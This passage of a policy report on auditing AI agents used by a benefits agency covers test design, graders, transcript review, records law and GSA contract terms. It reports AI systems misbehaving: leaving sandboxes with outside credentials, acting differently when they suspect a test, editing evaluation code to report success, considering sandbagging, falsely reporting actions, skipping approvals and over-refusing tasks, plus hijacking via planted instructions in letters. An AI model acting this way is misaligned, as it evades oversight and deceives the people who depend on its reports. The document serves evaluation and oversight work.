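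Ordinary software can grade some behaviors better than a person or a model. If the supervisor's login exists only for the test, software can find any use of it in the test system's access log. False reports are harder to grade because the grader has to compare the agent's claims with its actions over what may be hundreds of steps. People can't do this for 3,000 transcripts, so testers usually have a model grade them all, then check a portion by hand themselves.

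Ahlqvist and colleagues chose their grader by labeling 65 transcripts themselves and comparing several candidates with those labels. A grader that scored one quality at a time matched the human labels better than one that scored everything at once. They also averaged the scores of two models from different companies, which guards against a weakness that Lim and Neo acknowledge in their own study. Every grader in that study came from the same company as one of the tested models and may have favored that model or judged it differently. The benefits agency should avoid a grader built on the same model as its agent.

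Having the same model grade an answer several times adds little information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that on one set of problems, ten ratings by the same model were equivalent to only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. The model mostly repeated its mistakes, so a unanimous vote is weak evidence that the rating is right.

A grader that misses failures also weakens the bound. If it catches 80% of them, 3,000 runs with no flagged failures put the failure rate below 1 in 800 rather than 1 in 1,000. To measure the miss rate, the agency can insert transcripts with known failures. If the grader catches all 60 inserted failures, the rule of three puts its miss rate below about 5%. The inserted failures should include subtle ones, such as a wage check the agent started but never finished, because a grader that catches only blatant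 lies would score well on an easy set.

Apparent false alarms also need a careful reading. The blogger peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, skimmed runs in which a grader had flagged Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 for cheating, and at first blamed bugs in the grader. A closer look showed that the model had described its solutions with numbers that differed from those in its code. Graders also make errors. In *ShellBench*, 711 runs failed every criterion, including safety, apparently because the agent left no files to examine. These runs accounted for most of the apparent safety gap between the software packages that connected the models to their tools. Excluding them narrowed the range of average failure rates from 14.5–17.5% to 14.3–14.7%.

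The agency should have people read every flagged run and a random sample of the runs the grader cleared. Lim and Neo's graders marked close decisions as a "tough call". Doing the same would show the agency where its definition of failure is unclear. The agency should settle the definition after a pilot and not change it during the real test.

### Setting the pass threshold

The agency should set the threshold before seeing the results, or it will be tempted to choose one that the agent meets. It should base the threshold on the number of failures it could tolerate. Suppose the benefits agency decides that it could detect and repair 10 misused logins a month. With 2,000 locked files a month, that is a rate of 0.5%, and the agency would need 600 independent runs without a misuse to conclude that the agent's rate is below that. It could write 600 scenarios and run each once. If experts have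 less time to write scenarios than the agency has computing time to run them, it could write 330 and run each 10 times, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same scenario.

A rule that allows no failures would often reject good agents. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.1%, one-fifth of the maximum the agency allows, would have only a 55% chance of getting through 600 independent runs without a failure. A test roughly twice as long, with about 1,260 runs, could allow up to two failures and still keep the 95% upper bound at or below 0.5%. The same agent would pass that test about 87% of the time.

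Each behavior needs its own threshold. A false report of a wage check may lead to a wrong payment that the agency can later recover, while a letter with planted instructions that hijack the agent could work on thousands of claims once criminals share it. For planted instructions, it makes more sense to require that no known attack succeeds and to limit what a hijacked agent could do. A clean result in a fixed number of runs would not bound the risk from an attack that nobody has tried.

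The agency also needs a rule for retests. An agent whose true rate is exactly at the threshold has a 5% chance of passing one test by luck, but about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. If a vendor fixes a problem and returns, the agency should use new scenarios and report every attempt. It can also rerun the old scenarios, since comparing two versions on identical cases is a sensitive way to find out what changed.

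### What a pass is worth if the agent suspects a test

In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, which did well on a test much like the locked file. The test placed the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment that it should not leave. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. At a 3.1% rate, the benefits agent would still misuse about 62 logins a month in its 2,000 cases with locked files.

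The model also voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than other recent Claude models did. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version considered in 96% of cases that it might be under evaluation. Other developers' models do this too. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in one evaluation that the evaluators were reading its reasoning.

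A model that considers whether it is being tested may still behave as it would in real use. Anthropic's published principles for Claude encourage it to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. But some evidence suggests that suspicion affects behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's own analysis of a model's internal activity, which linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little indication of how these choices changed, or even whether the model behaved better or worse as a result.

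peralice ran a small experiment on the size of the effect. It used Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards. In one environment that offered an easy way to cheat, the model took the shortcut in 34% of runs. After peralice added a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence had little effect on the previous version, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work tentative, and it covers only one rather obvious trap. If a similar fivefold gap existed between testing and real use, an agent that passed at 1 in 1,000 might fail about 1 time in 200 at work.

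After the UK incident, both Anthropic and UK AISI found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Better training probably explains some of the drop from 39% to 3.1%, but test awareness may also contribute, and an agency can't tell how much each matters from the two percentages.

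A failure remains strong evidence even if the agent suspected a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by reasoning, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The paper advises evaluators to treat such behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning refers to a simulation. A vendor should therefore not be able to dismiss a misused login because the agent wrote that the claimant looked fictional.

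More realistic scenarios can make a passing result more informative. Ahlqvist and colleagues note that models in earlier work rated 95% of Petri transcripts less realistic than real ones, and they tried two remedies. In the first, the auditor drafts several versions of each step, and a copy of the tested model criticizes them and picks the most realistic. With this method, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the audit transcript more realistic in 26% of comparisons, up from 10%, but Claude Opus 4.8 did so in only 7%, up from 2%. The second remedy runs the agent inside the same software that surrounds it in real use. On coding tasks, this raised the share for Sonnet 4.6 from 9% to 21%.

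These gains are useful, but the models could still usually pick out the test. As the audits became more realistic, the auditor also drifted further from the behavior it was supposed to test. But the longer, more gradual audits brought out problems that had less room to emerge in cruder ones. In some, Opus 4.8 reported actions it had not performed and skipped required approvals, two of the failures a benefits agency would most want to find.

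Replayed real cases look more promising. Lim and Neo took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one partway through and had an auditor model continue it toward a prepared situation, such as the rejected credential. A judge model then compared these transcripts with other real sessions and picked them as more realistic in 42% of comparisons. The original sessions scored 43%, so the replays were almost as realistic, while Petri audits built from scratch scored 29%. The tested model's output showed a possible suspicion of a test in only 5 of 900 replays.

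The benefits agency has plenty of material for this method. It could replay the agent's work on closed claims up to the point where the agent looks up a record, then return an access error. The files contain private information, so the agency would have to run the test in its own systems or carefully replace the personal details. The evidence also has gaps, because Lim and Neo tested only coding work, and none of their three models was a Claude model, the family with the 96% result. A model can also suspect a test without writing that it does. And since a different model had produced the first part of each session, the tested model might have detected that the earlier work was not its own.

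Another inexpensive check is to run some of the scenarios twice, once with a sentence telling the agent that it is in a test. If the agent behaves much better with the sentence, its ordinary passes overstate how well it will behave at work. If its behavior doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, because the agent may already have suspected a test. The agency should therefore also report how often the agent voiced suspicion in runs without the sentence, and compare failure rates between the runs where it did and those where it did not.

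### The written finding

A report that the agent "passed safety testing" or had "0% failures" gives the agency almost nothing to rely on. *Limits of Statistical Assurance* notes that readers can interpret a count only if they know how the testers chose the cases, which behavior they looked for and what error they allowed. A percentage can also leave unclear whether the testers counted runs, scenarios or groups of attempts.

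For the locked-file test, a usable finding could read like this:

> The evaluator tested version 4.2 of the benefits agent, with the agency's instructions and copies of its tools, on 1,300 different scenarios, each run once. The agent encountered both the locked file and the login in 1,260 runs and used the login in two. The 95% upper bound on the rate of misuse is 0.5%, which meets the threshold that the agency set on March 1. At 2,000 locked files a month, that rate would mean up to 10 misused logins a month. In a separate check, the grader caught all 60 known failures. The agent's output expressed suspicion of a test in 210 of the 1,260 runs, and both failures occurred in the other 1,050.

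The last sentence would change how an official reads the result. If suspicion suppresses the behavior, the relevant evidence is two failures in 1,050 runs, and the upper bound rises to 0.6%, which misses the threshold. The report should give both calculations. It should also attach the scenario definitions, the grader's instructions and the transcripts of both failures, so that another evaluator can repeat the work and staff can look for the same pattern in records from real use. Vendors could train an agent on public scenarios, so the agency should keep the full set confidential and publish only a few examples.

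## Auditing transcripts before and after deployment

A behavioral evaluation covers only the situations its designers thought to test. Transcripts can also reveal problems that nobody anticipated. Before deployment, reading transcripts helps an agency check that it has interpreted the test results correctly. During a pilot, they show how the agent handles real cases while there are still few enough to read. Once the agent is in service, a monthly review can catch problems that were too rare to appear earlier or that a new version introduced.

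### What to record

The agency should settle what to record before the first test, because nobody can recover a missing detail later. For the benefits agent, an auditable transcript would include the following:

| What to record | Example | What reviewers can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Version 4.2, installed June 3 | Whether an update changed the agent's behavior |
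| All instructions, including the system prompt (the standing instructions for every case) | "Refer locked files to a supervisor" | Whether the agent broke a rule or never had one |
| Documents the agent read | A scanned letter with hidden text | Whether planted instructions caused the decision |
| Tool calls, results and errors | The wage service did not respond | Whether a reported wage check took place |
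| Credentials used and where the agent got them | A supervisor's login from a shared folder | Whether a valid login was also a permitted one |
| Human approvals | Who approved a draft, what they saw and for how long | Whether a caseworker really checked it |
| Recorded reasoning, where available | "The deadline is today, so I'll use this login" | What may have led to the action |

Kirgis and colleagues note that a reviewer needs an agent's full instructions as well as its actions to judge whether it cheated. The instructions can also contain the fault. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a large comparison of agents, reports that a ready-made agent for a customer service test had actual test questions among the examples in its prompt. Automated log review uncovered this after the agent's evaluation was finished.

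Full transcripts are safer than summaries. BenchGuard, an automated tool for finding faulty tests, caught 91.7% of the faults in one set when it had full transcripts and 83.3% when it did not. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* reports that the benefit was inconsistent on a second set, where BenchGuard had only summaries. The two sets may differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence against summaries.

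The agent must not be able to edit its own transcript. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has caught agents changing evaluation code so that it reported success. Access to the stored transcripts must also be restricted, because if the agent reads a supervisor's password, the transcript will contain it. Software can replace each password with its own label, such as "credential 17", everywhere it appears, so that reviewers could still trace the login from the shared folder to the records system.

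### Existing logging and records duties

Federal agencies already keep security logs. In May 2026, OMB's *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (M-26-14) replaced the 2021 rules. OMB now tells agencies to prioritize monitoring their networks in real time and being able to hunt for and investigate threats. OMB also gave the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 90 days to develop a more detailed logging design, according to FedScoop.

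Logs built for these objectives would normally cover the benefits agent's logins and connections but could easily omit its instructions, the letters it read and its reasoning. OMB also wants to limit logging costs, so a security office has little incentive to store 100,000 long transcripts a month. Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) reports that each agency's chief information security officer must submit an updated logging plan to CISA and OMB. An agency could add agent transcripts to that plan without waiting for a new rule.

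Records law covers more of the material. Agencies may dispose of AI-related federal records only under a schedule the National Archives has approved, according to the Archives' guidance. If the transcripts are federal records, the benefits agency can't let a vendor's system erase them after 30 days unless an approved schedule allows it. The agency should also keep the transcripts long enough to cover appeals, because a claimant may challenge a decision months after the agent made it.

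### Checking what the test results mean

Most published transcript reviews concern tests, and they have found some scores that were too high and others that were too low. Kirgis and colleagues reviewed 13 models on τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent handles requests from simulated airline customers under a written policy. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, especially those on which more capable agents did worse. Judge models then examined the transcripts for grading mistakes, and the researchers checked each suspect task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks, such as errors in the database or a "correct" answer that broke the policy. Removing those tasks raised the average share of tasks that an agent got right in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%.

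The review also found a weakness that was not visible in the overall scores. On 13 tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the airline's policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar overall scores, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often, granting credits, refunds or upgrades that the policy ruled out. Both models are old now, but a benefits agency would still want to know whether its agent approves a claim because the claimant keeps insisting, and it could not learn this from an accuracy score.

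UK AISI staff reviewed 6,390 transcripts and found, among other problems, that one model had refused about 30% of its tasks by submitting the refusal as its answer. Refusals that look like incompetence in a test of ability can look like restraint in a test of behavior, since an agent that declines to process a claim doesn't get far enough to misuse a login.

A model reading transcripts can make the same kinds of mistakes as the model it is checking. Kirgis and colleagues answer this reasonable objection by arguing that looking for one specific behavior in a finished record is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. Their argument is convincing for a misused login, but less so for a false report that can be detected only by comparing statements hundreds of steps apart. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* acknowledges that much of what practitioners know comes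 from informal experiments. An agency should therefore measure the accuracy of its automated reader on its own transcripts.

### Reviewing a pilot

A pilot gives the agency its first real transcripts. Suppose the benefits agent drafts decisions on 3,000 real claims, and staff read every transcript before any decision goes out. At ten minutes each, that takes 500 hours. A problem that occurs once in 1,000 cases would appear three times on average, with about a 5% chance that it doesn't appear at all.

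Such a pilot can rule out common problems but provides little evidence about rare ones. It also gives the agency the numbers it needs to plan later reviews, such as how often the agent encounters a locked file and how long a person takes to read a difficult case. Staff can use some of their labeled transcripts to refine the automated reader's instructions and the rest to check its accuracy. Kirgis and colleagues recommend this separation because such a reader usually appears more accurate on the examples people used to tune it.

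OMB's exemption for pilots makes this review easy to skip. The chief AI officer could make the review a condition of certifying the pilot and refuse full release until someone other than the developer has written up the results.

### The monthly review

With 100,000 cases a month, people can no longer read everything. The review could then work like this:

1. An automated reader, usually a model combined with ordinary software, checks every transcript against written definitions of unwanted behavior. It flags suspicious ones and cites the steps that caused concern.
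2. Trained staff read every flagged transcript and confirm or reject the problem.
3. They also read a random sample of unflagged transcripts, mixed in with the flagged ones so that they don't know which are which.
4. The auditor estimates how many problems the automated reader missed.
5. The auditor writes a finding, and the agency corrects the affected cases.

Suppose 100 of the month's 100,000 transcripts contain a real problem, and the automated reader catches 90% of problems and wrongly flags 1% of clean transcripts. It then flags 90 transcripts with problems and 999 clean ones, so only about 8% of the 1,089 transcripts sent to staff contain a real problem. Reviewing them all at ten minutes each takes about 180 hours, slightly more than one full-time employee works in a month.

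The agency can make the automated reader more or less sensitive. The alternatives in this table are illustrations, since the real tradeoff depends on the reader:

| Setting | Problems caught | False flags | Share of flags that are real | Hours of reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: catches 70%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 70 | 100 | 41% | 28 |
| Middle: catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 90 | 999 | 8% | 182 |
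| Loose: catches 98%, wrongly flags 5% | 98 | 4,995 | 2% | 849 |

Moving from the middle setting to the loose one catches eight more problems and takes almost 670 more hours. Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on the problem. For something rare and destructive, such as deleting a database, Kirgis and colleagues advise designing the review to miss as little as possible, since people can easily dismiss the false alarms. A stricter setting would suit minor errors that the agency can fix later.

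The problems that the reader misses are harder to count. At the middle setting, it leaves 98,911 transcripts unflagged, 10 of which contain a problem. If staff read 3,000 of the unflagged transcripts at random, they have about a 73% chance of finding none of the 10. By the rule of three, a clean sample of that size puts the miss rate among unflagged transcripts below about 0.1%, so the reader could still have missed up to about 100 problems. After 500 hours of reading, the agency would know only that the month's total was between 90 and roughly 190.

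Planted failures, which the agency already used to check its test grader, give a narrower estimate with much less work. If the automated reader flags 180 of 200 planted transcripts, its catch rate is about 90%, so the 90 confirmed problems suggest about 10 misses, and probably fewer than 20. The estimate holds only if the planted problems are about as hard to spot as the real ones, and it doesn't cover kinds of misbehavior that nobody thought to plant.

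Another option is to sample the cases where a problem is most likely. About 2,000 cases a month involve a locked file, and ordinary software can find them by their error messages. If staff spend 50 hours reading 300 unflagged transcripts from this group and find no misused login, the upper bound on the rate of missed misuse is 1%, or about 20 cases a month. The agency could spend another 50 hours on 300 transcripts drawn from all its work, mainly to look for problems it has not yet defined. Including the flagged cases, the review would take about 280 hours a month.

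The number of flags is also informative. If cases are independent and nothing changes, the monthly total would usually stay within about 65 of 1,089. A jump to 1,300 after the vendor replaces the model would mean that something had changed, though it might be the mix of claims. To rule out the automated reader as the cause, the auditor should keep using the same version of it or also run any new version on old transcripts.

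Someone could hide text in a scanned letter telling the automated reader to mark the transcript as clean, so the auditor should include such letters among the planted cases and give the reader no tools it could misuse. A monthly review also comes too late to stop a letter from going out. For actions that are hard to undo, the agency could run the automated reader first and hold flagged actions until a person clears them. At 1,089 flags a month, staff would have about 50 to review each working day.

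The written finding should give the number of transcripts the agent produced and the number the auditor received, since any gap needs an explanation. It should also report the confirmed problems by type, an estimate of how many the audit missed and how the auditor calculated it, any change in the agent's version, and what happened to the affected claimants. If the agent misused 90 logins, the official responsible for it also needs to know whether anyone has changed the passwords.

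### How far to trust the recorded reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. Kirgis and colleagues consider this reasoning especially useful for review because it often contains early signs of intent. In one evaluation they cite, OpenAI's o3 model considered underperforming on purpose and then gave an honest answer. A reviewer who saw only the answer could not have known that the model had considered underperforming.

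But the reasoning is not a reliable account of why a model acted. Mythos 5's claim that its targets were simulated, for example, could not explain all of its attacks. A model that expects evaluators to read its reasoning, as Gemini 4 Argon did, may write with them in mind. A vendor might also train an agent to avoid suspicious-sounding reasoning, which could reduce flags without changing what the agent does.

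Staff should therefore give incriminating reasoning much more weight than innocent reasoning. If the benefits agent writes that it will use a supervisor's login to meet a deadline, they should look closely at what it did next. They still need to check the access log even if the agent writes that it will follow the rules. Wherever possible, staff should base a finding of failure on tool calls and their results, and use the reasoning to work out where to look and what might have gone wrong.

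The auditor can measure how much the review depends on the agent's written reasoning by running the automated reader on the planted failures twice, once with the reasoning removed. If the catch rate drops from 90% to 60% and the agent has 100 problems a month, a new model that writes out less of its reasoning could raise the number of missed problems from 10 to 40 a month.

Vendors may offer a summary instead of the full reasoning. GSA's March 2026 draft AI contract clause listed summaries of intermediate reasoning steps as an example of how vendors could support human oversight, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026). A summary can help a caseworker follow a decision, but it could leave out the one sentence about the supervisor's login, so an auditor should ask for the full reasoning.

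### Who may read the transcripts

The benefits agent's transcripts contain medical files, earnings and home addresses. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts how agencies disclose such records, but it lets agency employees see them when their duties require it. GSA's clause also limits what contractors may do with Government Data, meaning what the government puts into an AI system and what the system produces from it.

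It is not entirely clear how much of a transcript counts as Government Data. GSA's March draft, *Proposed Government AI System Terms and Conditions*, expressly included logs and metadata among the outputs. The final version excludes "technical system-level generated information", according to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A vendor could argue that this exclusion covers a bare list of tool calls and error codes, even though reviewers would need that list to trace a borrowed login. The argument is much weaker for a tool result that contains a claimant's earnings. An agency can avoid the dispute by naming every part of the transcript in the contract.

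Removing claimants' names is not enough, because the final clause also protects "government usage context". GSA defines this as records that exist because the government used the AI and that reveal how the government works or support a material inference about its nonpublic activities, workloads, priorities or methods. It also covers records that reveal such things only when combined. A month of anonymous transcripts, for example, would still show how many claims the agency receives, how it checks them and which folders hold passwords. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, reports that the definition resembles a test proposed by Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University.

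These protections make it hard for a vendor to do the review alone. GSA's June draft called for technical barriers to keep the vendor's staff from seeing Government Data in normal operation, including audit logs that track activity without displaying the data, according to the law firm PilieroMazza. Such logs protect claimants, but nobody could use them to check whether the agent invented a wage figure. The final clause lets hosting, support and similar service providers have access "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract, as Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports. The agency should therefore keep the full transcripts in its own systems and let others in on different terms:

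| Reader | Access | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Agency reviewers | Full transcripts of the cases assigned to them | A need tied to their duties, and a log of who opened what |
| Inspector general | Everything the agency holds | The office's own legal authority, without the vendor's consent |
| Outside auditor | Full transcripts, inside the agency's systems | A contract with the agency, no copies, and limits on what it may publish |
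| Vendor | Redacted excerpts of confirmed failures | Use only for repairs, then deletion |

The Inspector General Act entitles inspectors general to the records available to their agencies. GSA's clause binds contractors, so an agency can't use it to withhold those records from its own inspector general. But an inspector general can read transcripts in the agency's own systems more easily than those only the vendor holds, which is another reason for the agency to keep a full copy.

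The terms an outside auditor works under depend on who hires it. GSA's final definition of a subcontractor includes any firm that provides services to the vendor in connection with the contract and handles Government Data. An auditor hired by the vendor would probably fit that definition and have to accept the vendor's terms for passing the clause down. If the agency hires the auditor, the agency can set the terms. The agency should agree in advance that it may remove personal details and sensitive facts about its operations from a published report, but not the failure rates.

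Kirgis and colleagues suggest anonymization and controlled access to address concerns about privacy and trade secrets. But anonymization can also remove evidence. If software replaces every claimant's name with the same word, reviewers can no longer look for unequal treatment. Realistic substitute names that preserve the relevant differences would work better, though a reader might still identify a claimant from other details.

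The vendor needs enough information to fix a failure, but it seldom needs the real file. The June draft barred contractors from using Government Data to train or improve their models. If an agent used a borrowed login, for example, the agency could invent a claim with the same locked file and shared folder, confirm that the agent fails on it too, and send the vendor that transcript instead of the real one.

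## Writing the audit into the contract

An agency can't do this audit without the vendor's cooperation, because the vendor usually controls the model version, the service that runs the agent and at least part of the transcript. OMB's memos bind agencies, but a vendor owes only what its contract requires. If the benefits agency's contract leaves out test access, the vendor can refuse it. A contract can secure that access, along with the agent's records, warning of changes and a remedy if the agent fails.

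### What OMB wants in the contract

M-25-22 comes closest to requiring an audit, with its terms on regular evaluation and access for independent evaluators. It also tells agencies to settle who owns the data and custom work, to stop vendors from training commercial models on nonpublic agency data without consent, and to protect themselves against dependence on one vendor. Such dependence would weaken an audit, because an agency that can't move its records and instructions to another product can hardly reject an AI agent that fails the audit.

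The memo doesn't cover common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors, so an office assistant could fall outside it.

M-26-04 covers large language models (LLMs), the kind of model inside most agents. It implements a July 2025 executive order that allows agencies to buy only LLMs that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Agencies must write those principles into their contracts. If an agency terminates a contract because the vendor violated them, the order makes the vendor pay the cost of shutting the system down.

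The model cards and benchmark scores that agencies collect under M-26-04 can help a buyer decide which vendors to examine more closely, but the developer tested the model without the agency's instructions, folders or records system.

### Which agents the GSA clause covers

GSA's clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, puts obligations on the vendor. GSA issued it as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. Under *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), such changes apply to solicitations issued on or after the effective date, and contracting officers may add them to existing contracts "with appropriate consideration", which means giving the vendor something in return.

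According to Wiley's alert, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause applies when the government buys an LLM, chatbot, agentic system or LLM-enabled productivity tool that handles Government Data, as long as the LLM is a material feature of the product. That wording should cover the benefits agent, the coding agent and the office assistant, although the high-impact label would probably not apply to the last two.

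But the deviation governs only GSA's own contracting, so an agency that buys an agent under its own contract has to add similar terms itself. The clause also doesn't apply when a contractor uses an LLM only in its internal systems. Suppose the benefits agency hires a company to process claims, and the company's staff use an agent to draft the decisions. The company could argue that it sold a service and used the agent only internally, though claimants would face the same risks. Will reports that the contracting officer can apply the clause to such tools by identifying them. The officer should do so for claims work.

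### What the vendor owes under the clause

In the wording Will quotes, the government may run its own automated tests of an LLM's safety, bias, truthfulness and "other factors determined by the Government". The last phrase would cover borrowed logins and false wage checks. The list also includes "unsolicited ideological content", which an administration could use for political ends. The government may suspend use of the LLM at any time.

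Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, explains that the government can run its benchmarks on the system as configured for the agency's users, and that the vendor must make best efforts to supply the tools for this. Zava recommends trying this during the pilot, since a demonstration on a separate copy of the model may not show how the purchased service behaves.

The vendor must also give notice within seven days of identifying a material change that weakens safeguards or behavioral constraints, increases bias, or degrades performance or truthfulness. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the vendor evaluated it and the harm found. The benefits agent handles about 23,000 cases a week, so it could process that many in its weakened state before the notice was due, in addition to any it handled before the vendor identified the change.

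Separately, the vendor has 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause itself. Neither deadline clearly covers a newly discovered old flaw. For example, if the vendor's engineers learn that the agent has always borrowed logins when blocked, nothing has changed, and the vendor may not have violated any term about data or documentation.

Zava reports that the vendor of an agentic system must provide a summary of intermediate actions, model routing and retrieval sources, but only to the extent that the system performs and records those functions. A vendor can therefore provide less if its system records less. GSA warns in the clause that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning".

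The vendor must also supply some documents on request, including its methods for testing against the unbiased AI principles. If the government terminates an order for cause, the vendor's liability for decommissioning costs is capped at 25% of the value of the affected order, or $500,000 on a $2 million order. Those costs probably wouldn't include the staff time needed to reopen wrongly decided claims, which could easily cost more.

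### How the clause changed during 2026

GSA published two drafts before the final version. The first, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), came out on March 6. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) called it the "most comprehensive attempt" so far to define what contractors owe when they use AI in federal work. After heavy criticism, GSA published a revised draft on June 17. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares the two drafts. The table shows the changes that matter most for an audit.

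| Term | March draft | June draft | October clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI covered | Any AI supplied to the government or used in performing the contract | LLMs that process government data, except in products such as word processors | LLM products the government buys, including agents and productivity tools |
| Tests by the government | At any time, on its own benchmarks | At any time and unannounced, on its own benchmarks | On its own benchmarks |
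| Vendor's duty on truthfulness and neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow the unbiased AI principles | Must ensure that the LLM follows them | "Reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity |
| Suspension | Until the vendor addresses the problem | Until the vendor addresses the problem | At any time |
| Cap on decommissioning costs | None | A percentage that the contracting officer sets | 25% of the order |

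The March draft gave the government a license to use the AI for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing requests on the basis of the vendor's policies. GSA dropped both terms in June. The ban on refusals could have conflicted with a behavioral audit, which may credit an agent for refusing a harmful instruction. GSA also replaced a ban on foreign AI components with a preference for American ones. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists further protections that vendors gained in June, including an exception for trade secrets and a chance to fix problems before termination for cause.

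More than 75 comments followed over the summer. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI and to the unbiased AI principles. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Center for Democracy & Technology and two other advocacy groups also criticized the principles in a joint letter. GSA then removed most of that language. It also limited the terms that vendors must pass down to subcontractors that handle government data, which is close to what Nvidia had asked for.

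The June draft let the government keep its benchmarks and methods secret unless it cited biased AI as grounds for acting against the vendor. The final clause keeps the right to test, and the wording that Will quotes does not require the government to announce a test. But Will and Zava do not mention the secrecy terms when they describe this right, so an agency should write into its own contract that the scenarios stay confidential.

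The agency has some protection even without such a sentence. Test scenarios should count as Government Data, so the limits on how a vendor may use that data should apply to them.

### A right to test, but no duty

The March draft did not require anyone to test an AI system before deployment. Its closest provision asked vendors to make commercial efforts to evaluate outputs regularly against verified facts, which would not detect the use of a borrowed login. Neither Will nor Zava reports that the final clause requires testing before deployment. The vendor must report how it evaluated a harmful change, but only after it has identified the harm.

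The existing duties come from OMB's two memos and fall on the agency. The benefits agency must therefore test its agent and, if it buys through GSA, has a right to the access it needs. But it could satisfy the duty by checking payments on old claims and never use the right for anything more. For a coding agent without the high-impact label, the agency has only a loosely worded duty to test at the time of purchase.

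### What an audit clause would add

An agency could fill these gaps with a page of its own terms. For the benefits agent, they might read:

> 1. The agent may not process real claims until an auditor chosen by the agency has completed a behavioral audit and the agent has met the thresholds in Attachment A.
> 2. The vendor will provide a test copy of the agent with the same model version, instructions, tools and permissions as the production system, and a complete transcript of every test run.
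> 3. Except for urgent security fixes, the vendor will give 30 days' notice before changing the model, instructions, tools or safeguards. It will keep the audited version available until the new one passes.
> 4. The vendor will report any failure of a kind listed in Attachment A within seven days of discovering it, whether or not a change caused it.
> 5. If the agent fails an audit, the vendor will correct the fault at its own expense. Until the agent passes, the agency may limit it to drafting, disable its tools or withhold payment.

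*Audit before acceptance.* When the government buys equipment, it inspects the delivery before accepting it, and payment normally follows. A cloud service has no comparable step, since the agent is available as soon as someone creates an account. The first term therefore requires the audit before the agent handles its first real claim. A contracting officer could also buy a short base period for testing, with an option for full use that the agency exercises only if the agent passes. Letting an option lapse is easier than terminating a contract. If the audit must use real claims, as in a supervised pilot, the first term would need an exception for cases where staff check every decision before it goes out.

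*Access to the deployed configuration.* GSA's clause gives access to the production system, which works well for asking a chatbot 1,000 questions. Testing the benefits agent there could send out real letters and payments, so the second term calls for a test copy. A test copy with an older model or stricter permissions could pass an audit that the real agent would fail, so the vendor should also provide a record of the settings in both systems for the auditor to check that they match.

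The contract should name the agency's independent auditor, or at least state that the agency may appoint one. GSA's clause gives testing rights to "the Government", and a vendor might question whether that includes an outside firm. The March draft expressly allowed government contractors to use the system. The contract should also limit the vendor's objections to real conflicts of interest. Otherwise the vendor could reject one firm after another until the deployment deadline forces the agency to accept the vendor's own results.

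Attachment A would list the behaviors, the number of runs and the failures allowed, while the scenarios stay secret. For misused logins, it could allow two failures in 1,260 runs, as long as the failures are on different scenarios. The vendor would then know the standard it has to meet, which answers a fair complaint about secret tests.

The attachment also needs a rule for retests. If the agency allowed one retest on new scenarios, the chance of rejecting an agent with a true failure rate of 0.1% would fall from about 13% to about 2%. But the chance of passing an agent exactly at the 0.5% limit would rise from 5% to almost 10%. The agency can offset this by making the second test longer or stricter.

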